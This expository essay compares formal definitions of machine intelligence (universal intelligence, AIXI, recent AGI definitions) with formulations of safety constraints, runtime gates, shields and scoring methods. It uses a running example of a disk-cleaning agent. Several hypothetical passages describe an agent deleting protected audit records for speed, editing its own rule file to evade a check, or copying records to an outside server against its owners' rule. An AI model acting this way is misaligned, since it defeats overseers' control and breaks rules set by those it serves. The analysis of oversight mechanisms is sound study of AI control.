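# Defining intelligence and safety constraints together

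## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

A formal definition of machine intelligence is a rule that turns a system's behaviour into a score. The best-known definitions score how well a system achieves goals and set no limits on the actions it may take. A safety constraint is a condition on actions or outcomes that the system must meet however much it would gain by breaking it. Researchers can either include such constraints in the definition of intelligence, so that a system that breaks them cannot earn a full score, or measure safety separately. The choice is partly about words, but it also affects what people can infer from a high score before they give a system real work.

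Suppose two software systems are each told to free a certain amount of disk space on a company's nearly full server by midnight. They are also told to keep the audit records. One system compresses old files until there is enough room, and the other deletes the audit records. Both would get full marks on a test that measures only free disk space at midnight. One could argue that they are equally intelligent because both did the job, and that deleting the records was a fault other than stupidity. One could also argue that keeping the records was part of the job, so the system that deleted them failed at it.

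### Agents, environments and rewards

The usual vocabulary for this question comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses it to define intelligence. An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, so both disk-cleaning systems are agents. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose each action based on what has happened so far. The environment is whatever the agent acts on. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how good the agent's current situation is.

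Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent wins both if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are strongly biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

They chose a reward signal because they wanted to cover agents that understand no language. We can't explain a goal to a dog in words, but we can give it a treat when it does the right thing. The agent therefore always aims to collect reward, and the environment sets the particular goal by determining what produces reward. In the disk job, the sentence about the audit records reaches the agent as an observation. It is part of the goal only if the reward depends on whether the records survive.

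### The formula for universal intelligence

Informally, Legg and Hutter take intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula puts a number on this:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, and Υ (a capital upsilon) is its score, which they call universal intelligence. Each μ is one environment. The sum runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe, including those that involve chance, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward an agent with policy π can expect to collect in μ.

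K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed general-purpose computer called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long string of coin flips almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program, so simple environments dominate the sum.

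This weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter wanted agents that reason this way to score well on average. The weighting also gives specialized agents low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would get a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else, so its score would be very low. A simple learner that only tracks which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher.

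Nobody can compute the real sum, because it has infinitely many terms and no program can calculate K in general. A toy version with three environments and invented complexities shows how the sum behaves. In all three, the agent reads the same instruction to free the space and keep the audit records. The job comes up only once, so the agent cannot learn from mistakes. Compressing files meets the deadline in 80% of runs, while deleting the records always meets it.

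| Environment | What earns a reward of 1 | K | Weight | V, compressing agent | V, deleting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Space free by midnight | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B | Space free and records intact | 5 | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | Space free and records gone | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |

With only A and B in the sum, the compressing agent scores 0.8/8 + 0.8/32 = 0.125, and the deleting agent scores the same, 1/8 + 0 = 0.125. Adding C leaves the compressing agent at 0.125 and raises the deleting agent to about 0.156. The exact figures are arbitrary because the complexities are made up, but the deleting agent's penalty in B and bonus in C cancel as they would in the full sum.

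### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The policy that maximises Υ is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined some years before the measure. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score is expected. A weighted sum of expected rewards over many environments equals the expected reward in one large environment that mixes them in proportion to their weights. AIXI is the policy that does best in that mixture. At each step it gives less weight to environments that fit badly with what has happened so far, looks ahead over every possible future, and picks the action with the greatest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it depends on K.

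AIXI is optimal on average, so it can still do badly in particular environments. A toy AIXI that knew only environments A, B and C would compare 0.125 with 0.156 and delete the records, which would earn it nothing if it was in B.

Legg and Hutter openly accept losses of this kind. They describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Every "yes" wins the note until the thirteenth, when the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots the player. On their view, "yes" was still the intelligent answer in round thirteen, given what the player knew. By the same reasoning, agents that break a rule lose very little on this measure if the penalty comes only in a few complicated environments.

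### Why the measure favours no rule of conduct

The full sum contains many environments like environment C, though C may look contrived. Any environment that rewards keeping the records has a mirror image that rewards deleting them. The program for the mirror image needs only a short extra instruction to swap the two cases, so the mirror image is also in the sum, usually with a weight that is not much smaller. An action affects the score only through the reward that follows it, and every action is rewarded in some environments and punished in others.

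Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turned this observation into a theorem by proving that every policy is Pareto optimal across the computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The proof takes any policy and any supposedly superior rival, and finds a history after which the two choose different actions. It constructs an environment that reproduces that history, and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it is not superior. The deleting agent, the compressing agent and an agent that does nothing are therefore all Pareto optimal, and any ranking among them has to come from the weights.

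None of this means the measure is biased against following rules. In an environment that runs long enough to give feedback, a high-scoring agent learns whether obedience is rewarded and acts accordingly, and an agent that means to follow rules needs much the same skill to understand them. Obedience may also be rewarded in most of the simpler environments that contain instructions, but the formula does not guarantee this, and which environments count as simple depends on the reference machine.

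### How scores depend on the reference machine

Changing the reference machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. This bound makes the choice of machine harmless for many purposes, but less so here, because each bit doubles or halves a weight. If a different machine described environment B in three bits instead of five and left A and C unchanged, the compressing agent would score 0.2 and the deleting agent would stay at about 0.156. That would reverse their ranking, so the toy AIXI would keep the records.

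Leike and Hutter showed how extreme this can be. Their simplest example puts 99.9% of the weight on one environment, in which the agent's first action determines whether it gets reward 1 forever or 0 forever. On that measure every policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. If the first action is whether to keep the audit records, a policy's score depends almost entirely on whether it follows the rule, but the high score could go to following it or to breaking it, depending on which choice is rewarded.

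The "dogmatic prior" is a subtler case that can be built around any computable policy. It adds a trap, an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. The trap gets a weight of 1/2, and the ordinary mixture gets ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. As long as the agent follows the policy, both produce the same observations, so the agent's belief in the trap stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99% for ε = 0.01. Departing from the policy then has an expected reward of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Whenever following the policy has an expected reward above ε, it is the only optimal choice.

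An AIXI built for one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. For any fixed AIXI, there is a measure on which it scores almost nothing while some other agent scores almost 1. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", comes within a small margin ε of the top score on some machine. That machine need not be very different from the ordinary one, at least in one direction. For ε = 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need at most seven extra bits to run on it.

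A designer could in principle use the dogmatic prior for safety by choosing a policy that never deletes protected records. But the agent would be sure to follow that policy only while it expected a value above ε from doing so. Otherwise, it could abandon the policy. A strict constraint has to hold in that case too, so this method does not provide one, even when the designer picks the right policy.

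Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and the theorems do not show that universal intelligence would rank agents absurdly if it were defined with a sensible machine. But nobody has a satisfactory criterion for "natural". Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists. Requiring short translation programs to and from a standard machine does not solve the problem, because someone must still choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Whoever picks the machine also decides, perhaps without noticing, how the measure ranks agents that keep a rule relative to agents that break it.

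### Two recent definitions

Newer definitions avoid the infinite sum but keep the focus on performance. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a well-educated adult, whom the system has to equal or surpass in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a taxonomy of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and divide general intelligence into ten domains worth 10% each:

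- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% on this scale, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

None of the ten domains sets a condition on how a system behaves, though two items come close. The commonsense part of general knowledge, worth 2%, includes questions about everyday morality, such as whether people would get angry at someone who burned children for fun. A right answer shows that the system knows what people condemn, but it might still do those things. Another item, "personalization adherence", tests whether a system remembers a user's rules and preferences and still applies them a week later without a reminder. The examples are minor rules such as always using the Oxford comma, and the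 item counts as a test of memory. It is worth 1%, so an agent that ignored every standing rule of this kind could still score 99%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also define some dangerous kinds of AI, such as "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI", again by what the system can do. They warn that a single total can mislead, since a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total. They give this advice only for cognitive abilities, but people who want to report safety separately could follow it too.

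*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study whose fourteen authors include Legg and Hutter, stays closer to the formula and uses universal intelligence as a background scale. It defines AGI as roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The comparison is with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is at the top of the scale. These definitions all describe levels of performance and set no conditions on how a system behaves.

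Genewein and colleagues raise safety elsewhere in the study, as part of an "Evaluation Problem". The problem is how to build tests that still give a useful signal for systems beyond human level, and how to keep those systems safe while they improve against the tests. They call this unsolved. They leave the question of which goals a superintelligence should pursue to the literature on AI safety and alignment. They also mention, for a different purpose, narrowing the set of all computable tasks to those of human interest, either by a hard cut or by shifting the weights. This change could also be a way to add constraints, but they note that a hard cut would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees.

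### Capability and propensity

Capability is what an agent can achieve if it tries, while propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose. Universal intelligence does not separate them, because it scores a policy, which is what the agent does. An agent that could collect reward but never does gets the same score as one that cannot. Legg and Hutter considered this case and set it aside because intelligence that an agent never exercises would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

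Leike and Hutter give the extreme example of AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that minimises expected reward and so gets the lowest possible score. Scoring that low is as hard as scoring at the top, since replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns a perfect minimiser into a perfect maximiser. The formula therefore places two equally able agents at opposite ends of the scale because their aims are opposite. Unexercised ability matters for safety because a new instruction or incentive may bring it out.

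The distinction also shows that the agent could have deleted the records for different reasons and left the disk in the same state at midnight. Suppose the company runs the job again with the audit records write-protected. If the deleting agent now compresses old files and finishes on time, it had the capability all along, and the deletion reflected its propensity. If it gets stuck, it may never have known how to free space in a permitted way. It may also have misread the instruction, which would also be a failure of capability.

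This leaves two positions to test, joint definitions and separate ones. A joint definition is a definition of intelligence, or of general intelligence, that an agent cannot fully satisfy while breaking the constraints. The deleting agent therefore cannot earn a full score, whatever the state of the disk. Separate definitions measure capability and safety separately and report both scores. The deleting agent may then earn a full score for capability, if it could have done the job without deleting the records, and a poor score for safety. Supporters of separate definitions can appeal to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

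When the task itself says to keep the records, both sides can agree that the agent that deleted them did the task badly. They disagree about an agent that breaks a standing rule, which some authority has set for every job the agent does but which no task mentions. The agent fully understands the rule and breaks it because doing so is quicker. Under a joint definition, this agent is less intelligent than one that keeps the rule, whereas under separate definitions it may be just as intelligent but less safe.

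## Safety constraints and the authority that sets them

Before a standing rule such as "keep the audit records" can count in any score, someone has to turn it into a condition that an agent either meets or fails. The same rule can be turned into several different conditions, and an agent can meet one while failing another. It also matters who may write the condition and who may rewrite it.

### Four kinds of constraint

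The simplest kind is a ban on actions. Let A be the set of all actions open to the agent, and let A_adm(s) be the subset that is admissible in situation s. The constraint is

a_t ∈ A_adm(s_t) at every step t

where a_t is the agent's action at step t and s_t is the situation at that step. For example, the agent may never run the delete command on the audit folder. Software can check such a ban before each action, as long as it has the facts about the situation right.

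A limit on expected cost applies to totals instead. The designer adds a second signal to the reward, a cost c that measures damage at each step. A constrained Markov decision process is the problem of finding the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ ε

r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over all the ways events could unfold. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and ε is the limit. For example, the agent may lose at most one audit record per run on average. The limit doesn't forbid any single action, and in some cases a penalty in the reward can have the same effect. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference on problems of this kind.

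*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) illustrates limits on totals with an electric car, which must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. A limit on average use would not be enough, because the car could run flat on one trip in ten and still meet the limit by using less energy on the other nine.

A limit on the probability of a violation deals with this. It has the form

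P(Σ c_t > η) ≤ δ

where η is the largest acceptable total cost and δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. For example, the chance of losing more than ten audit records in a run may be at most 1%. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the strictest version, in which the total must stay within the limit with probability 1.

The fourth kind is a condition on the whole course of events, usually written in temporal logic, a notation for order and timing:

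τ ⊨ φ

This means that τ, the full sequence of situations in a run, satisfies the formula φ. The formula G(¬lost) means that no audit record is lost at any step. Other formulas set an order, such as that the agent may not compress the records until a backup exists. An ordering rule like this can be rewritten as a ban on actions if the description of each situation includes what has already happened. Compressing is then inadmissible in any situation whose description doesn't include a backup.

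*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang et al., 2025) uses temporal logic to test AI agents in simulated homes. Some of its rules forbid a state, such as liquid near electronics. Others require a later action, such as eventually turning off a stove that is on. A monitor can enforce the first kind by blocking any action that would put liquid near electronics. The second kind is harder to enforce because, without a deadline, there is no definite moment when the agent breaks the rule; it could still turn the stove off later. Zhan and colleagues left deadlines out because current household simulators do not track time accurately enough.

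In the simulated runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the goal 67.8% of the time but reached it safely only 51.7% of the time, so nearly a quarter of its successes broke a safety condition. The runs are samples, so even a result with no violations would not have proved that an agent was safe.

### One agent, four verdicts

Suppose the server in the disk job empties its temporary folder every night. An agent never runs the delete command on the audit folder, and in 98 of 100 runs it loses nothing. In the other two runs, it moves 40 audit records to the temporary folder, and the server deletes them.

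| Kind of constraint | The rule | What the agent does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on actions | Never run "delete" on the audit folder | Never runs it | Meets |
| Expected cost | Lose at most 1 record per run on average | Loses 0.8 on average | Meets |
| Probability of a violation | At most a 1% chance of losing more than 10 records | Has a 2% chance | Fails |
| Course of events | No audit record is ever lost | Loses records in 2% of runs | Fails |

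An agent can also meet the limit on probability while exceeding the limit on expected cost. If it loses exactly two records in every run, it never loses more than ten, but its average of two is over the limit.

A limit on the average cost can still guarantee a limit on the probability of an unsafe step if the cost is well chosen. For a run of T + 1 steps, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each unsafe step a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step a cost of −δ/(T + 1). If N steps are unsafe, the total cost without discounting is N − δ. Keeping the expected total at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that expected number, so it is also at most δ.

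The converse does not hold, because an agent can meet the probability limit and still exceed the cost limit. Suppose δ is 1% and an agent has a 0.5% chance of spending ten steps in danger. It meets the probability limit, but its average number of unsafe steps is 0.05, five times what the cost limit allows.

The formulas also don't specify when a constraint starts to apply. An agent that learns by trial and error may have to break a rule to find out that breaking it has bad consequences, so it can do damage during training even if it meets the constraint perfectly afterward. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore considers constraints that must hold with probability 1 even during training, a requirement that matters in areas such as planetary exploration and healthcare.

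### What makes a constraint governed

None of these formulas specifies who set the constraint. The limit of one lost record could come from the company, a regulator, an engineer or the agent itself. A constraint is governed if an authority other than the agent sets it and can change it. To tell whether a constraint is governed, one has to know who set it, who may change it and whether the agent can alter it.

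If the disk agent merely resolves never to delete audit records, it has a constraint but not a governed one, because it can drop the resolution. If the company instead writes the rule but keeps it in a file the agent can edit, an agent short of space could edit the file and then delete the records. Every action would be admissible when the agent took it, and the log would show no violations.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets out a theory of AI assistants that can act without being asked, and makes control over the rules part of it. The theory has no experiments behind it yet. Each agent has a constraint structure with three parts:

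- a yes-or-no test of which sources of information the agent may perceive
- a yes-or-no test of which behaviours it may choose in the present situation
- bounds on what learning may change

The disk agent, for instance, might be allowed to read file names but not the contents of the records, and to compress files but not delete them. It could learn which files compress well, but it could not relax the rule about audit records.

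The agent then chooses the behaviour with the highest value among those that pass the test. Waiting, monitoring and doing nothing are always available, so an agent with no permitted way to act on the world can still hold back. This works better for bans than for duties, because an agent can break a duty, such as turning off the stove, by waiting.

When an agent acts for someone, its constraints come partly from a mandate, which is a record of what the agent may do. The person creates this record and can revoke it. For example, "Take care of my travel" might become a spending cap and a ban on unconfirmed bookings. An ordinary instruction cannot widen the mandate, even if it comes from the person who granted it. That person has to amend the record formally. Text on a web page that tells the agent to do something does not count as an instruction.

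Other parties can impose hard limits too, and the agent may do only what all of them permit. If the company allows the agent to delete audit records after five years and the tax authority requires seven, the agent has to keep them for seven. Ferreira also separates authority over an agent's behaviour from the power to switch it off. A software vendor may be able to switch off an agent whose mandate belongs to a customer.

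Hard limits change only by explicit approval, never as a side effect of learning. Two software components that are not trained models enforce these limits. A "consent gate" controls what the agent perceives, and an "action firewall" stops forbidden actions before they take effect. Ferreira puts both outside the learned system because an agent that has drifted, or that an attacker has taken over, should not be the only judge of its own limits. Learning has no gate of its own, but Ferreira restricts it to approved channels that keep earlier versions and can undo changes.

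The test of behaviour has a weakness, because its inputs include the agent's own understanding of the situation. An agent that mistakes the audit records for temporary files could pass when it should fail.

### Setting the bounds and choosing within them

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, give the admissible set a more detailed form for company software. They divide the work between a reasoner, which proposes actions, and a runtime, the software that carries them out. The runtime computes

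A_adm = {a ∈ A : Feasible(a) = 1 and Risk(a) ≤ ρ_max}

Feasible(a) equals 1 only if the action passes seven tests. They cover the user's authority, the tool, the data, the budget, any human approval required, the audit trail, and whether a run that has used much of its budget has saved anything usable. Risk(a) is an estimate of the remaining danger, and ρ_max is a ceiling that is lower when the stakes are higher.

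Among the admissible actions, the runtime looks for the proposed actions with the most value for the task, after deductions for risk and cost. A forbidden action stays forbidden however valuable it would be. Ferreira's agent also checks permission before value. The main difference is the risk ceiling, which makes admissibility depend partly on an estimate of risk. An action that fails one of the seven tests is still inadmissible, even if its estimated risk is low.

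Tripathi and colleagues also describe how to combine rules when several authorities constrain the same agent. The platform, the team, the user, the agent's configuration and the approval for publishing it as a service can each add a layer of restrictions. The runtime keeps only the tools that every layer allows and uses the smallest budget. It requires human approval if any layer does, and it applies every layer's record-keeping duties. If the platform allows reading, compressing and deleting with a budget of $10, and the team allows only reading and compressing with a budget of $20, the agent may read and compress and spend up to $10.

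The combined rules are provably the loosest that still satisfy every layer. Any layer can therefore tighten the limits, but a restriction goes away only when every layer that imposed it lifts it. The same holds when one agent hands work to another, so an agent cannot escape a ban by delegating. One drawback is that two sensible sets of rules may allow no useful action in common.

The gate admits exactly the actions that pass the tests and the risk ceiling. As Tripathi and colleagues point out, this follows directly from how they define the set, so it is no evidence that the tests are the right ones or that their inputs are accurate. They split the remaining danger into two parts:

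P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed | facts right)

Their algebra deals only with the second term. Even a flawless gate will let the agent empty the audit folder if someone has labelled it as temporary storage. In their evaluation, the runtime intervened in 94.8% of rule-breaking events, and agents still completed 86.9% of tasks.

### Machine-checked proof that the gate comes first

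A gate only works if the agent cannot act without going through it. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) addresses this with proofs in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof. In McCann's model, an agent's program can act on the outside world only by issuing requests, such as a web request or a call to a language model. An interpreter runs four checks on each request, carries it out if it passes, and then runs three more stages, which include recording what happened. If a check fails, the program loops forever and nothing happens outside it.

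McCann defines a safety property and proves that a program lacks it if the program acts on the world with no check beforehand. McCann also proves that every program run through the interpreter has the property, whatever the program computes and even if it never stops. The result also covers programs that supervise other programs, however many levels there are.

The property alone does not guarantee that every request is checked. It uses a true-or-false flag that becomes true at the first check, whatever the outcome, and stays true, so a program that ran one check and then acted without restriction would still have the property. Each request is guaranteed its own checks because McCann built the interpreter to wrap every request separately. Another machine-checked theorem shows that, in a model of the working system, a denied request has no outside effect.

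These results rest on four assumptions:

- Rocq's own proof checker is sound.
- The two code libraries behind the proofs are sound.
- The working software matches the model.
- Nothing affects the world by a route outside the model, such as a hardware fault or a hacked machine.

McCann tested whether the software matched the model on more than 70,000 random inputs. The 188th exposed a bug in which the software refused a command that the model allowed, because an entry was missing from the software's list of capabilities. After the bug was fixed, the tests found no more disagreements, though random tests cannot rule them out. Two of McCann's five main results are proved only on paper, but neither is about enforcement.

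McCann's proofs cover which actions a program may take and under what rules, but not whether a language model's output is harmful or false. A proved gate will reliably enforce its rules even if they are bad.

### Obeying, doing no harm and sharing values

An agent complies if it stays within the constraints in force. It is harmless if its actions harm nobody. It shares the rule-maker's values if its own goals lead it to rank outcomes as the rule-maker would. Gates and admissible sets are tools for compliance, so a joint definition built on governed constraints would require compliance but not harmlessness or shared values.

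An agent can follow its rules and still cause harm. In *Cognitive Admission Control*, He and Yu (2026) describe an agent with permission to switch a company's main database to a spare copy. If the copy is out of date, the company may lose its recent data even though the agent was allowed to make the switch. Their system therefore requires evidence that the copy is current and that the old database is cut off. If evidence is missing, the system requests it instead of guessing. The agent cannot modify the evaluator or the rules, and the system gives the agent's own beliefs no special weight, which partly addresses the weakness in Ferreira's test.

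He and Yu ran 390 local trials of this system. The agent's action went ahead safely in 120 of them, and no harmful action got through. A simpler system that checked its rules against live data completed just as many, but it let through a failure built into the trials, in which the supporting evidence was not independent. He and Yu promise only that actions meet the rules. A genuine sensor can still report a false value, whoever writes the rules can forget something, and several agents can do damage together while each obeys its own rules.

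An agent can also break a rule without causing harm, as the disk agent would if it deleted audit records that happened to be exact duplicates of records stored elsewhere.

An agent can also comply with a constraint without sharing the values behind it. If the audit records are write-protected, the deleting agent may comply fully, but its only goal is still free space, and it would delete the records if the protection were removed. The more effective the protection is, the less one can infer about the agent's propensity from a clean log.

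Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez draw the same distinction in their survey of what researchers mean by "safe". Some researchers mean that the agent keeps to its constraints, and others that its objective matches the true purpose of the task. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez argue that an agent with the wrong objective cannot be safe, however good its algorithm is. That claim is too strong if "safe" means compliant, since outside enforcement is meant to work even when the agent's goals are wrong. But the wrong objective does matter when the rules have gaps, because an agent whose only goal is free space has an incentive to find the temporary folder.

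Conversely, an agent might share the rule-makers' values and still break their rule. For example, an agent that cares about honest accounts as much as the company's owners do might see a manager about to destroy the audit records and copy them to an outside server, which the owners' rule forbids.

An agent can also be harmless without sharing the company's values, or share them and still do harm. For example, an agent that cares only about free disk space can run for years on a server full of junk files without hurting anyone. But even if an agent values the audit records exactly as the company does, it can mistake an old backup for the latest one and overwrite the only good copy.

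## Definitions that contain both capability and constraints

If software can check whether an agent breaks a rule, a measure of intelligence can include that rule in at least five ways. A test can block forbidden actions, lower the score for each violation, count only successes without a violation, rank agents first by safety and then by success, or set separate minimums for safety and success. These methods can rank the same agents differently, even when everyone agrees about what each agent did.

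Suppose a company gives three agents the same ten server jobs, all under the standing rule to keep the audit records. Agent R (reckless) finishes nine jobs but deletes audit records in four of them. Agent C (careful) finishes six and never breaks the rule. Agent I (idle) does nothing, so it finishes no jobs and breaks no rules. For job i, let f_i be 1 if the agent finishes and 0 if it doesn't, and let b_i be 1 if the agent breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. With n jobs, a measure of success alone is

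F = (1/n) Σ f_i

R scores 0.9, C scores 0.6 and I scores 0.

This formula gives every job the same weight. One could use the weights from universal intelligence instead, but the rule would then have to be defined for every computable environment. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an action is only a symbol whose effects depend on the environment, so someone would have to specify which symbols count as deleting audit records in each one.

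### Blocking forbidden actions

The first method takes forbidden actions away before the test begins:

(1/n) Σ f_i^adm

Here f_i^adm is 1 if the agent finishes job i when it can choose only admissible actions. Reinforcement learning researchers call this restriction shielding. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), software called a shield lists the safe actions at each step, and the agent picks one. This is equivalent to giving the agent a new decision problem without the unsafe actions, so the score measures how well the agent does at a different job from the original.

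Blocking doesn't change the scores of C and I, which never try to delete the records. If R gets stuck on all four jobs where it would have deleted them, it scores 0.5, below C. If it finds a permitted way to finish two of those four, it finishes seven jobs in total and scores 0.7, above C.

A shield needs some way to tell which actions are unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The admissible set in situation s is

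A_adm(s) = {a ∈ A(s) : risk(s, a) ≤ δ}

where A(s) contains the actions available in s and δ is the largest acceptable risk. If no action passes, the shield falls back on the least risky ones, so the agent always has a move but may exceed the limit. The limit also applies to each action separately. An agent that takes a hundred independent risks of 1% has about a 63% chance of at least one violation.

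Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways. Agents with shields set at 1% and 0.1% soon earned high rewards and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another grid, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to do so and its reward stayed low, while the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. Blocking actions can therefore improve performance as well as safety, at least while an agent is learning.

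A gate also doesn't have to limit what an agent can compute. McCann proves that programs whose every request passes through the gate's checks can still carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can perform. The proof assumes that the checks let the program use its memory. The result doesn't help with jobs that require a forbidden effect. For example, if a job needs more space and the only way to free enough is to delete audit records, which the rules forbid, the agent can't finish the job within the rules however much it computes.

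### Penalties and clean successes

A penalty leaves every action open and subtracts an amount λ for each job in which the agent breaks the rule:

(1/n) Σ (f_i − λ b_i)

R now scores 0.9 − 0.4λ, while C stays at 0.6 and I at 0. R and C tie at λ = 0.75, and C is ahead at any higher value. Once λ exceeds 2.25, R falls below the idle agent too. λ is the number of finished jobs that one violation cancels out. If the company thinks losing audit records is as bad as missing two deadlines, it should set λ to 2, which gives R a score of 0.1.

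One can avoid choosing λ by counting only clean successes, meaning finished jobs in which the agent kept the rule:

(1/n) Σ f_i (1 − b_i)

R scores 0.5, C scores 0.6 and I scores 0. Zhan and colleagues reported this kind of rate for household agents. Completion under Policy, a metric for agents that use websites, has the same form.

The drawback is that violations in failed jobs don't affect the score. If C had deleted audit records in all four of the jobs it failed to finish, it would still score 0.6. An agent that expects to miss its deadline can therefore break the rule without lowering its score. A penalty would account for these violations by lowering C's score to 0.6 − 0.4λ.

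### Safety first, success second

A stricter method ranks agents by safety and uses success only to break ties. This is a lexicographic ordering, so called because dictionaries also compare first letters before they look at second letters. Let B = (1/n) Σ b_i be the share of jobs in which an agent breaks the rule. Agent X ranks above agent Y if

B_X < B_Y, or B_X = B_Y and F_X > F_Y

C comes first, I second and R last. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for goals with this structure. They maximise one reward signal, then maximise the next without giving up any of the first. Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithms converge to policies that are optimal in this sense, and use the algorithms to impose safety constraints.

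The ordering ranks the safer agent higher however small the difference in safety is. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that under a lexicographic objective, the smallest gain in the top priority outweighs a large gain in the next one. Ranking the idle agent above R may seem reasonable, since R destroyed records in four jobs, but an agent that finished a million jobs and broke the rule once would also rank below the idle agent.

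I's high rank also depends on the rule being a ban rather than a duty, because an agent can break a duty by doing nothing. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* compares lexicographic objectives to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first of those laws includes a duty as well as a ban, since it forbids a robot both to injure a human and to let one come to harm through inaction.

In practice, two equally safe agents will often have slightly different violation rates in a long test, just by chance. The ordering would then rank them by that difference and ignore a large gap in success.

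### A minimum standard for each

The remaining method sets two thresholds, and an agent passes only if it meets both:

F ≥ θ and B ≤ δ

Suppose the company requires agents to finish at least 50% of jobs and break the rule in at most 5%. Only agent C passes. Agents R and I fail for opposite reasons, but the company can't see this unless it also looks at the two rates. If it raises the required completion rate to 70%, no agent passes.

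| Method | R | C | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Forbidden actions blocked, R finds no new routes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Forbidden actions blocked, R finds two new routes | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Clean successes only | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Safety first, success second | Third | First | Second |
| At least 50% finished, at most 5% with a violation | Fails | Passes | Fails |

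### Working under enforced rules and keeping rules unenforced

R scores 0.7 with deletion blocked, yet it breaks the rule in 40% of jobs when nothing stops it. These figures don't conflict, because the score measures what R can do within the rules and the percentage measures its propensity to break them. In at least two of the four violations, R could have found a permitted route.

The company should therefore prefer R if the gate will stay in place. If R will run without a gate, the company should prefer C unless it thinks the harm from a violation is less than three quarters of the value of a finished job.

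The blocked-action score isn't a joint definition, because an agent could earn full marks behind a gate and then break every rule once someone removed the gate. The penalty score and the count of clean successes are joint definitions, since an agent can earn full marks only by finishing every job without a violation. A pair of thresholds is a joint definition in the strict sense only if it allows no violations.

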